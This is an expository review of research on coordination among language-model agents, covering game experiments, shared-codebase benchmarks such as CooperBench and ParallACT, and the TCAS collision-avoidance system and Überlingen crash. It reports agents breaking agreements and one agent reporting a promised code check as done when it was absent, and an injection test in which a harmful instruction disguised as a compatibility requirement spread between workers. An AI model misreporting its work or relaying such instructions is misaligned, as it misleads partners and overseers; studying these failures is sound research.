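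Comparing only the groups that were told about message visibility avoids most of these problems. Their success rate still fell from 70% with full visibility to 5% in the ring, but the agents in the ring were both missing a message and aware that it was missing. A cleaner test would tell every group the number of players, ask them all the same question, and vary only the sentence about hidden messages.

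The told agents may have been acting rationally. An agent in the ring that fully trusts its two neighbours needs only a 30% chance that the unseen player will come. But it also knows that every companion is missing a message and may be hesitating for the same reason. A public broadcast removes this worry because everyone knows what everyone else has heard. The untold agents succeeded partly because they misunderstood their situation, a mistake that happened to be harmless when every companion was willing to hunt stag.

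### Steadier play is not the same as predictable play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents change their action from one round to the next, whereas the stag hunts above measure whether agents cooperate. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of one of four games: the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, or an easy game in which cooperation is best whatever the other player does. Each game appeared in six settings, such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 pairings, both agents sent a one-sentence message before every round.

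Messages cut the average rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. The rate fell by a statistically significant amount in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and rose by a statistically significant amount in five. In all five, the prompt presented the game as a social or team interaction.

The average hides large differences between models. The last two columns of the table below assume an observer who knows how often the model usually switches and always guesses the more common outcome, either "it will switch" or "it will repeat". Both columns are calculated from the switching rates averaged over the four games.

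| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages | Correct guesses, no messages | Correct guesses, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 94% | 89% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 68% | 83% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 63% | 71% |

Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched at every opportunity. An observer who knows how often a player switches can predict one who alternates between stag and hare as easily as one who always hunts stag. The hardest player to predict would switch half the time. Messages made Gemma and Falcon agents more predictable to this observer. Although switching fell the most among Qwen and Granite agents, they became slightly less predictable.

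An agent that sticks with one action can also play badly. In this version of the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. Two agents who always hunt hare average 1 point per round, while two who switch together between stag and hare every round average 3. An agent may also have a good reason to switch, for example when its partner changes course.

Agents that switched less usually did better. Across the four games, messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents chose the cooperative action by 26 to 30 percentage points, and the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 points per agent per round. These gains are better evidence that messages helped than the fall in switching is. Switching fell least in the stag hunt, where Falcon's rate barely changed, from 25.1% without messages to 24.6% with them.

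Lorè and colleagues then checked whether the agents were responding to the content of the messages. They kept the history of play fixed, replaced the latest message, and calculated how likely each model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, unrelated text lowered it about as much as the real message did. Some of the reduction therefore came from having extra text in the prompt. But when the researchers presented the unrelated text as a message from the partner, expected switching rose in all four models, so the content made some difference. These models are very small by the standards of 2026, and their tendency to alternate may not carry over to larger ones.

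### Agreements that don't survive the conversation

One word is enough to coordinate agents when it names the whole plan, but in a game designed by Yao and colleagues, agents have to explain what they need and work out a plan together. Two agents buy resources from a common supply. Each has private projects that turn particular mixtures of resources into points, for example three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing.

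The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, released between August 2025 and early 2026. None was its maker's flagship, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their models' sizes. The researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information. Poor results therefore suggest that the models had trouble working together, not that they were unable to find the best plan.

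Agents earned more joint reward when they could talk. In the scenarios with the most conflict, communication raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the best possible. In scenarios where both agents could fully achieve their goals together, it rose from 57% to 87%. Talking helped even there because several good plans existed and some of them clashed with each other.

Even so, in 15.7% of rounds with conversation, the agents bought more than the supply. A language model that classified the transcripts found a broken agreement in 41.7% of these rounds. Suppose there are ten units of stone, and one agent proposes taking six and leaving four. The other agrees and buys four. If the first agent then recalculates its purchases and buys seven, both lose everything. Yao and colleagues found cases like this in which the proposer's private reasoning never mentioned its own proposal. In others,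 the proposer noticed a more profitable option after the partner had agreed, and abandoned the plan. The classifier agreed only moderately with human readers, so the 41.7% figure is approximate, but the overspending was recorded in the game itself.

Psychologists call it *grounding* when people in a conversation make sure they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. The agents often skipped this. They sometimes proposed a division in the first message, before either had described its projects, and in the first round about a fifth of such proposals determined what the partner bought. They also stuck to mediocre plans, repeating exactly the same purchases 29% of the time after a round that had gone passably but could have gone better.

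To test whether missing information was the main problem, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which each agent saw the other's projects before the conversation.

| Measure | Private projects | Projects shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of best joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint plan | 52.9% | 50.0% |
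| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disclosing the agents' goals prevented some serious mistakes but didn't reliably help the agents find the best plan. They settled on a plan early and became less likely to revise it. They also broke agreements about as often as before. The disclosure didn't cover the agents' policies, and an agent that knows what its partner wants may still not know whether the partner will keep its word.

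In the scenarios with the most conflict, pairs of different models did at least as well as pairs of copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 80% of the best joint reward together, compared with 64% and 68% when each played with a copy of itself. Trained Hanabi agents did better with copies of themselves because their private codes failed with agents they hadn't trained with. Models that can explain themselves in English need such codes less.

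### Cat or dog, without a conversation

Agents can't always talk before they play. In the guessing game that Hayler and colleagues used, the only signal is a light with no agreed meaning. As in the version for trained agents, strangers do best if Alice takes down the wall to show Bob the animal, which earns the pair 5 points. With these payoffs, Bob should guess from the light only if he is more than 52.5% sure what it means, and otherwise quit for half a point. Two codes work equally well, so he has no reason to be that sure.

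The failed pair described at the start departed from this reasoning because each model found a different "natural" code. Gemini 3 Pro matched the active choice, turning the light on, with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 thought of the light as a warning, matched it with the dog, and didn't consider quitting.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write computer programs to play both roles, and the programs used additional "natural" codes. Some paired the animals with the light settings in what they took to be alphabetical order, which made "on" mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "off" mean cat. Even an agreed alphabetical rule could fail between agents reading the game in different languages, because dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*) in German. The programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs by different models played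 together. The programs couldn't read each other, so this was not a test of program equilibrium.

Some models that chose each move directly failed to use any code. When asked 100 times to play Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast from late 2025 consistently turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two much smaller models, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 32B, usually took down the wall. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested newer and larger models, varying how much they reasoned before choosing a move. The table shows how often each model took down the wall.

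| Model | Little reasoning | Medium | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, especially Claude Opus 5. The older GPT-5.2 had taken down the wall about 75% of the time, far more often than a newer model from the same company.

Knowing more about the partner didn't help either. When GPT-5.2 was told that it was playing with an identical copy, it took down the wall only about 5% of the time and turned on the light the rest of the time. In principle, an agent that knows its partner is a copy could work out how the partner will read a signal. GPT-5.2 acted as if it could rely on a shared habit, but it didn't have a consistent one.

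Labels can help when they suggest the same answer to everyone. One of the other games has two codes worth 10 points and a safe choice worth 8. The cards are numbered 1 and 2, and the signals are called A and C. Programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels, such as other-play, would have made the safe choice and scored 8.

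A label can also mark one option when there is a good reason to choose another. In a version of the lever game, one lever has a slightly higher payoff than the others, and a big red arrow points to a different lever. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six attempts. Both choices make sense, but agents that choose different levers score nothing.

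### Giving every agent the same principles

If independent developers can't agree on a code for every situation, they could still agree on general principles. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added it to every agent's prompt. The principles tell agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To identify such actions, an agent checks whether an equally good code could replace the one it is using, or whether two similar players could swap roles.

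Written principles are a limited form of inspectable policy. An agent that has read them and knows that its partner follows them can rule out some of what the partner might do without seeing the partner's code. Some AI companies use similar documents, called constitutions, to guide their models' behaviour.

The researchers tested the principles in the guessing game with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all released in late 2025 or 2026. Each of the 16 possible pairings of models as Alice and Bob played five games. The pairings averaged 3.3 points without the principles, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with them. Giving the models examples of successful play in other games instead raised the average only to 4.3, and some pairs still did badly. The principles made play more reliable but did not raise the best scores, since a few pairs had averaged 6 or 7 points without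 them by using the light.

In a ten-round version of the game, the same caution reduced the expected score, because a pair can create a code as it plays. Suppose Alice sends a signal in the first round and Bob guesses what it means. He has an even chance of gaining or losing 10 points, but the result shows both players how he reads the signal. If they keep to that code, they earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 90, compared with 50 for playing safe every time.

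Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both scored exactly 50, because the agents treated every code as arbitrary, including one they could have established a round earlier. These figures may overstate how much the principles lower scores, since copies probably share habits that unrelated agents don't. Among programs written by different models, the principles raised the average in this game from 25.5 to 36.2, which is still less than safe play would have earned.

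The ban on arbitrary roles had a similar effect in a game where two agents must cross a fragile bridge without both staying on it for long. Either can go first, but one of them has to. With the principles, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents failed in 30% of games, up from 14% without them, because each waited for the other. Their average score still improved from about −150 to −16, since the penalty for waiting is much smaller than the penalty for breaking the bridge. Agents need a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing at random whether to wait, and the ban doesn't provide one.

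These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from transparency. In the guessing game, Alice only has to take down the wall, and any sensible Bob will then name the animal he sees. The principles could work as good advice to Alice even if Bob had never read them. To separate the effect of advice from that of transparency, researchers could give both players the same principles but tell only some players that their partner has them too.

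Shared text can also lead agents to a worse outcome. In another part of their study, Madmoun and Lahlou had their four models play a series of simpler games before the public goods game with punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to every player's prompt. Many of the early games rewarded defection, and some lessons recommended defecting from the first round. Groups given the lessons averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for groups that had no earlier games or lessons. Groups that played the same earlier games but received neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully" instead of lessons averaged 251.1.

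## Language-model agents working on shared tasks

Two programmers changing the same software have much more to settle than players in a stag hunt, who can state their whole plan in one word. The programmers have to agree on details such as who will edit which lines, what each new function will be called and what it will return. They may also not find out whether their parts fit until they put them together. Programming is a convenient test of joint work because researchers can run the finished code and see whether it does what both programmers wanted.

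### Two features, one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to each add a different feature to the same open-source software. Each agent could read only its own feature's description, and worked on a separate copy of the code where it couldn't see its partner's changes. The agents could message each other in plain English at any time, and each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. When both had finished, the researchers merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed all the tests.

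The benchmark contains 652 of these tasks across 12 software libraries and four programming languages. Experienced programmers designed the features to overlap, and in 77.3% of tasks even their own separate solutions conflict. They also wrote a joint solution for each group of features, which shows that the features are compatible. A small language model resolved trivial formatting conflicts, so that pairs wouldn't fail because they indented their code differently.

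Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded in only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. The paper's abstract gives a smaller average drop, of 30%, across all five models tested. The difference is probably due mostly to the two small Qwen models among the five, whose success rates could not fall as far because they seldom succeeded even when working alone.

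In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues tested whether pairs fail simply because one of the agents can't program its feature. They looked only at tasks in which each agent could complete its own feature alone, and found that the best models still failed about half the time as pairs. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents, so splitting the work doesn't make the tasks very hard for people.

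The gap between pairs and single agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents more effort for coordinating than harder ones do. A simpler explanation for the narrower gap on the hardest tasks is that a single agent rarely solves them, so a pair can't do much worse.

### Agreeing where to edit and agreeing what to build

Removing the message channel made no statistically significant difference to any of the five models' success at producing working software. But the agents did use the channel, spending up to a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. For four of the models, messages also significantly reduced merge conflicts, which arise when two sets of changes alter the same part of the code.

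Agents can avoid merge conflicts by agreeing on where each of them will edit, but their program will only work if they also agree on what they are building. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects the function to return a dictionary, a different data format. Their changes merge cleanly, but the program doesn't work.

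Choosing between a list and a dictionary is a matching game, because either format works if both agents use it. Unlike the players with the light, these agents could settle the question in one sentence. But they first have to notice the choice, and an agent that considers a list the obvious format may not think to mention it. In one failure that Khatua and colleagues studied in detail, the agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

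Merge conflicts were less common when the first message contained a plan, occurring in 29.4% of those runs compared with 51.5% of the others. The difference was significant at seven of the eight difficulty levels. Pairs that avoided conflicts sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that had conflicts. Successful pairs also mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5).

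These comparisons don't show how much agents would gain if someone made them plan first. The agents chose when to plan, and they may have done so more often when the work was easy to divide. Khatua and colleagues point out that questions could likewise be a symptom of trouble rather than a cause of it. They tried to improve coordination by rewriting the prompts, but the gains were marginal.

### Promises that a partner can't check

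Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent knows its partner's plan but works as if the partner won't carry it out | 42% | Both agents announce their changes to the same feature, but one writes its code as if the other's won't exist |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and later reports it as done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
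| Communication: the agents never exchange the information they need | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

With a sample of 50, the margin of error on the largest share is about 14 percentage points, so expectation failures may not really be more common than broken commitments. But it is fairly clear that most of these failures happened after the agents had exchanged the relevant information.

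The agents' messages are cheap talk, apart from the steps they use up, because the recipient can't see the code in the sender's workspace. Aumann's objection doesn't apply, because a broken merge makes both agents fail and neither gains by misleading the other. A promise to add a check is therefore self-signalling, but it helps little if the agent forgets to add the check or its partner doesn't take the promise into account. Game theory usually assumes that players carry out the actions they have chosen and remember what they have heard. Agents that do neither reliably can fail even when their incentives are perfectly aligned.

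Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may add to the problem. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But a partner in a separate workspace can offer only such claims. The paper's experiments don't test this hypothesis.

Some pairs coordinated well without special instructions, but this was rare. These pairs confirmed who would do what, assigned each other exact ranges of lines, or offered a choice between two complete plans that specified both agents' actions. Khatua and colleagues propose making promises easier to check, for instance by having agents paste the first line of a new function into a message so the partner can see its name and inputs.

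### Knowing what the partner has to do

The agents in CooperBench know that they are teammates. Mediratta and colleagues studied agents that work for different programmers and may not know about each other. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests. In 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, as with the list and the dictionary. In the other 85 pairs, which are contradictory, the requests require changes to the same code that clash when combined mechanically, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. For example, each request might add a new option at the same position in a command.

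For 85 of the pairs, the table shows how often agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, satisfied both requests. Cost is the weighted number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, relative to the number used when one agent is given both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Cost | Complementary pairs solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
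| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

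Knowing about a partner did not help significantly on its own. Messages added to the cost and recovered only a little of the lost performance. When each agent had its own inbox instead of a shared message file, checkpoints raised success on contradictory pairs to 32%, significantly above the 16% for unaware agents. However, this cost more than twice as much as using a single agent. Mediratta and colleagues repeated the experiment with three open-weight models, each running in two different agent programs. Across the six combinations, average success on contradictory pairs was 60% for one agent, 19% for two unaware agents and 24% for two agents with messages.

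In 58% of the contradictory failures, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of combining the two passed both sets, so most of these failures were not due to poor programming. Letting agents run their own tests while they worked raised the single agent's success rate to 98%, but agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, reached only 38%. In 53% of the complementary failures, the code merged cleanly but then broke because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

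When the agents could exchange messages, they usually discussed the right subject. In contradictory pairs, 88% of conversations dealt with the disputed code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21–23% before making their first edit. Automatic delivery would prevent this, but it isn't enough by itself, since CooperBench delivers messages automatically and exchanging them didn't raise success there either.

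Even pairs that agreed on a correct design sometimes failed. Some agents changed variable names or the style of quotation marks, which caused merge conflicts. In other runs, the agents deferred to each other, like the agents waiting at the fragile bridge. Each left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the disputed code.

Success rose sharply when each agent could read its partner's request. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory requests, the agents decided who would own the disputed code, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Pairs of agents that named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those that didn't. But the prompt also told the agents to solve both problems together, so the improvement can't be attributed only to seeing each other's requests. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work while the other withdrew.

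Agents that took turns did almost as well without exchanging any messages. The second agent started from the first one's finished code, so it could see decisions that an agent working at the same time would have had to ask about. Taking turns cost about the same as having two agents work at once, unaware of each other. Giving each agent another turn raised the cost substantially without significantly improving success. Agents taking turns also have to wait for each other, which would be impractical with a hundred agents.

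More transparency didn't always help agents that took turns. When they could also see the history of who had changed what, the share of handovers in which the next agent overwrote much of the earlier work rose from 15% to 30%. The history showed who had made a change but not why. Transcripts suggest that agents with the history often compared a partner's change with their own request, took it for a mistaken attempt to fulfil that request, and replaced it. Agents without the history sometimes accepted their partner's code as part of the existing program and built on it. With the open-weight models, seeing the history lowered success on contradictory pairs from 60% to 53% on average, although the drop was significant in only two of the six combinations.

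### Shared records and a lead agent

A later report from the CooperBench project, CooperBench (2026), compared ways of organising agents built on GPT-5.5. In one, two equal partners could fetch each other's code through Git, a program that tracks versions. In another, a lead agent and a member each wrote a feature, and the lead then combined the two features. The lead and the member shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes.

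| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners with Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member with shared records | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The penalty for working as equal partners was much smaller than in the original experiment. The agents used a newer model and had access to each other's code, so the report can't show which change reduced the penalty. The size of the penalty is also uncertain. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) gives a single agent's success rate as 48% instead of 56%, which would put the partners slightly ahead.

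The project's researchers removed parts of the lead-and-member arrangement one at a time, on about 50 tasks, to find out which parts mattered. The agents solved 31 of 50 tasks with the complete arrangement, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Without the formal protocol, under which the lead spent time chasing the member to mark items as done, they solved 35 of 50. Having a lead is therefore not enough without somewhere to write things down. These results may overstate the value of the records, though, because agents that normally rely on a scratchpad may do worse without it than agents that never had one.

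The lead also delivers one combined version, which nobody does in a team of equals. If two partners' changes conflicted, the scoring used only the first agent's, which lacked the second feature. Access to each other's code also led 32% of pairs to submit identical code, because each partner adapted to what it saw the other doing and copied until both had the same feature and neither had the other one. The lead avoided this but worked for about two more minutes after the member had finished, and most of the remaining failures came from combined code that didn't run.

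AgentRoom tests a closer form of sharing, in which two agents work in the same live workspace. The shared workspace made teams less likely to abandon their work and made their results more consistent, but it didn't improve average quality much. An earlier, larger estimate of the benefit proved unreliable when checked, because the scoring had rewarded quantity of code, one of the comparison runs was unusually bad, and a bug had kept the agents from sharing their edits.

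### Checking the code against the agreement

An agent can read a shared note and still ignore it, just as it can ignore a message. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave part of the coordination to the harness, the software that runs the agents and carries out their actions. In their system, a leader divides a programming project among several workers. The workers can't send each other messages and communicate only through two kinds of record.

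Workers can attach findings to the code they describe. For example, if a worker discovers that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, it can attach this fact to the function. The harness then shows the finding to any other worker that opens that code, so workers don't have to remember an earlier message about it.

The other kind, called a contract, states what a piece of code will be called, what inputs it takes and what it returns. The harness acts on each contract in three ways:

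- It creates a placeholder for the promised code, so that other workers can write code that refers to it before the real version exists.
- When the real version arrives, the harness compares it with the contract and rejects it if it finds a mismatch.
- If a worker changes the contract, the harness notifies everyone who depends on it and doesn't let them finish until they have read the new version.

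The comparison checks the code without running it, so it can catch a missing input or a wrong name, but not a wrong calculation in a function that has the promised form.

Xue and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks with five models. On average, its teams passed 52.1% of the hidden tests, compared with 47.1% for a single agent and about 41% for a team that exchanged ordinary messages. Both kinds of team had three workers, the same plan and the same division of work, so the 11-point difference between them comes from how the workers communicated.

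It is less clear how much each part of the system contributed to its success, because the teams with records also had the automatic delivery and the checks. In another test, Xue and colleagues started with workers in separate workspaces and a manager to merge their code, then added the two kinds of record one at a time. Sharing the workspace and adding findings cut the average number of tokens per project from 12.3 million to 9.2 million, and adding contracts cut it to 8.0 million. But that test measured token use, not how much each part contributes to success. In the full system, the harness found at least one breach of contract in 54% of projects, so the agents evidently couldn't be relied on to keep their agreements.

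Removing the message channel also has a security benefit. The researchers gave one worker a harmful instruction, disguised as a compatibility requirement, and told it to pass the instruction on. In teams with messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and a worker acted on it in eight. With records only, it reached no other worker, because the compromised worker tried to use a channel that no longer existed. The researchers didn't test instructions hidden in the records.

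### Rules that agents can read and rules that the software enforces

Besides contracts for individual pieces of code, a team may need general rules about how to work. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents propose such rules when they run into recurring problems. For example, a rule might require a second agent to check any change to a shared interface against up-to-date tests. Once the team approves a rule, the software uses it to determine what agents should do next and can block work that doesn't comply.

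Du and colleagues tested their system, Relic, on 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent solved 26 tasks, and ordinary pairs solved 13, again half as many. Pairs using Relic solved 28, so Relic eliminated the loss from working in pairs, but the two-task lead over the single agent is too small to mean much.

Relic's pairs differed from the ordinary ones in many ways besides the learned rules. Agents using Relic also reviewed each other's code, kept a shared main version up to date and tested their work after combining it. At the end, both submitted the same joint version, which by itself removes the final merge, where many ordinary pairs fail. Du and colleagues didn't test the parts separately on these tasks, so the result shows that a pair can recover the loss, but not which part is responsible.

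They also report a success rate of 79.1% on the full benchmark, compared with 74.4% for the CooperBench project's lead-and-member team. Before calculating these figures, they excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Some of the exclusions are clearly reasonable, such as a task where the option is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the tests. But they looked for broken tasks while running their own system, which had failed 123 of the excluded tasks and passed only 21. Without these exclusions, Relic scored 63.0% and the lead-and-member team 63.5% on the 616 tasks for which Relic had a result. The two systems also used different models.

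Pairs of agents did worse than single agents even when the broken tasks were removed. On the 469 tasks that Du and colleagues kept, the CooperBench project's single agent solved 66.3% and its pairs of equal partners solved 59.1%, a slightly larger gap than on the full set.

A separate experiment, on programming projects that Du and colleagues built themselves, compares readable and enforced rules more cleanly. New teams started with no inherited rules, with rules from earlier projects as text, or with the same text enforced by software. Teams without inherited rules passed 25.4% of the tests, teams with the text passed 34.6%, and teams with enforced rules passed 41.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of enforcement over text alone runs from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small.

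Text alone seems to have helped, as the shared principles did in the guessing game. Enforcement can help further by making a partner's behaviour more predictable. An agent that knows the software will block an unreviewed change doesn't have to trust its partner to ask for a review.

### When another agent is worth the cost

Coordination becomes harder as a team grows. In a small test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, success would fall somewhat even without coordination problems, because more features would have to work. If features succeed or fail independently, the 68.6% for two agents implies about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that larger teams did have more trouble coordinating. But the pairs in this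 test did far better than the 25% typical of the leading models, so the tasks may not be representative.

Working in parallel can save little time. In the CooperBench project's tests of GPT-5.5, the median pair of agents, with each agent writing one feature, finished only 24 seconds sooner than a single agent writing both. Xue and colleagues estimated that teams exchanging ordinary messages used about 27% of their tokens exploring things another worker had already explored, and another 22% redoing work because the parts didn't fit. Their own system reduced this waste but still used 46% more tokens than a single agent.

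The extra effort is more likely to be worthwhile on large projects. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, Xue and colleagues found that a single agent scored higher than the teams on easy projects and slightly higher on medium ones. The team with contracts scored highest on hard projects. The researchers then let a leader using Claude Opus 4.8 choose the number of workers for each of 104 projects, instead of always using three as in the earlier tests. The leader chose a single worker for 39 projects, which cut their average time from about 12.5 minutes to under 7 without lowering the score. The average score across all 104 projects also stayed the same.

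Stronger models may gain less from working in a team. On one of the three benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.55 alone and 0.66 in a team with contracts, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 alone and 0.70 in a team. A broader study by Yubin Kim and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* compared 260 combinations of models and team structures on six benchmarks. It found that the benefits of collaboration depend on the task's structure and can shrink as individual agents become more capable.

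A single agent isn't always an option, however. Mediratta and colleagues point out that thousands of developers in a large organisation may each send an agent to work on the same code. One agent could handle all the work only if someone first collected every request in one place, which would cause delays and create a single point of failure.

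## Coordination in systems already in use

Two airliners on a collision course also have no single agent in control, because a different crew flies each one. The crews have less than a minute, and one should climb while the other descends. Airliners carry equipment that exchanges messages to choose which plane does which, so they offer a long record of machines coordinating in practice.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

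The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of controllers on the ground. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) that early designs needing no cooperation from the other aircraft proved impractical. One problem designers couldn't solve was that two aircraft need compatible manoeuvres, which requires a reliable link between them.

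TCAS repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, and these radio devices reply with information such as altitude. It uses successive replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the two aircraft are closest. If they are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, they have 40 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend".

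When both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate their resolution advisories as follows.

1. One device identifies the other aircraft as a threat, usually slightly before the other device does the same. It chooses a direction based on the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
2. It sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction. If it has chosen to climb, the message rules out climbing for the other. It repeats this once a second for as long as the advisory lasts.
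3. The second device checks for such a message before choosing. If it finds one, it chooses the opposite direction and sends a matching message back. Since version 7.0, it can overrule the first choice in some cases where the aircraft would have to cross each other's altitude.
4. If both devices choose at the same moment, they may pick the same direction. Each transponder has its own numerical address, and the device with the higher address then reverses its choice.

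The last step solves the problem of two driverless cars that follow the same rule and both wait. The addresses differ, so one rule produces two different actions. Either the higher or the lower address can safely give way, as long as every device follows the same convention. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, four manufacturers sell TCAS equipment, and all use the same logic for avoiding collisions and coordinating.

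The messages only make the advice compatible. Pilots still have to follow it, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will start within five seconds.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had the collision avoidance system TCAS. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the events from flight recorders, TCAS data, and radio and radar recordings.

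A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations and was busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
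| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises "descend", and the captain complies | The crew begin to descend as TCAS advises "climb" |
| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the advisory, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
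| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The TCAS devices on the two aircraft had exchanged messages successfully. The Boeing was 25 to 50 feet lower, so TCAS told it to descend and the Tupolev to climb, which kept them from crossing. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because only the Tupolev would have descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both descended.

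No one involved could see both plans. The controller didn't know about the advisories. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, but part of the report coincided with a call from the Airbus, and the controller didn't notice it. The Tupolev's crew knew about both instructions, but when they decided what to do, they didn't account for the fact that TCAS was probably giving the Boeing the opposite advice.

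The crews had also trained under different rules. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator based its training on FAA guidance, which the investigators considered clear. Under International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules, pilots were to use their best judgement, which makes each crew's response harder for the other crew to predict.

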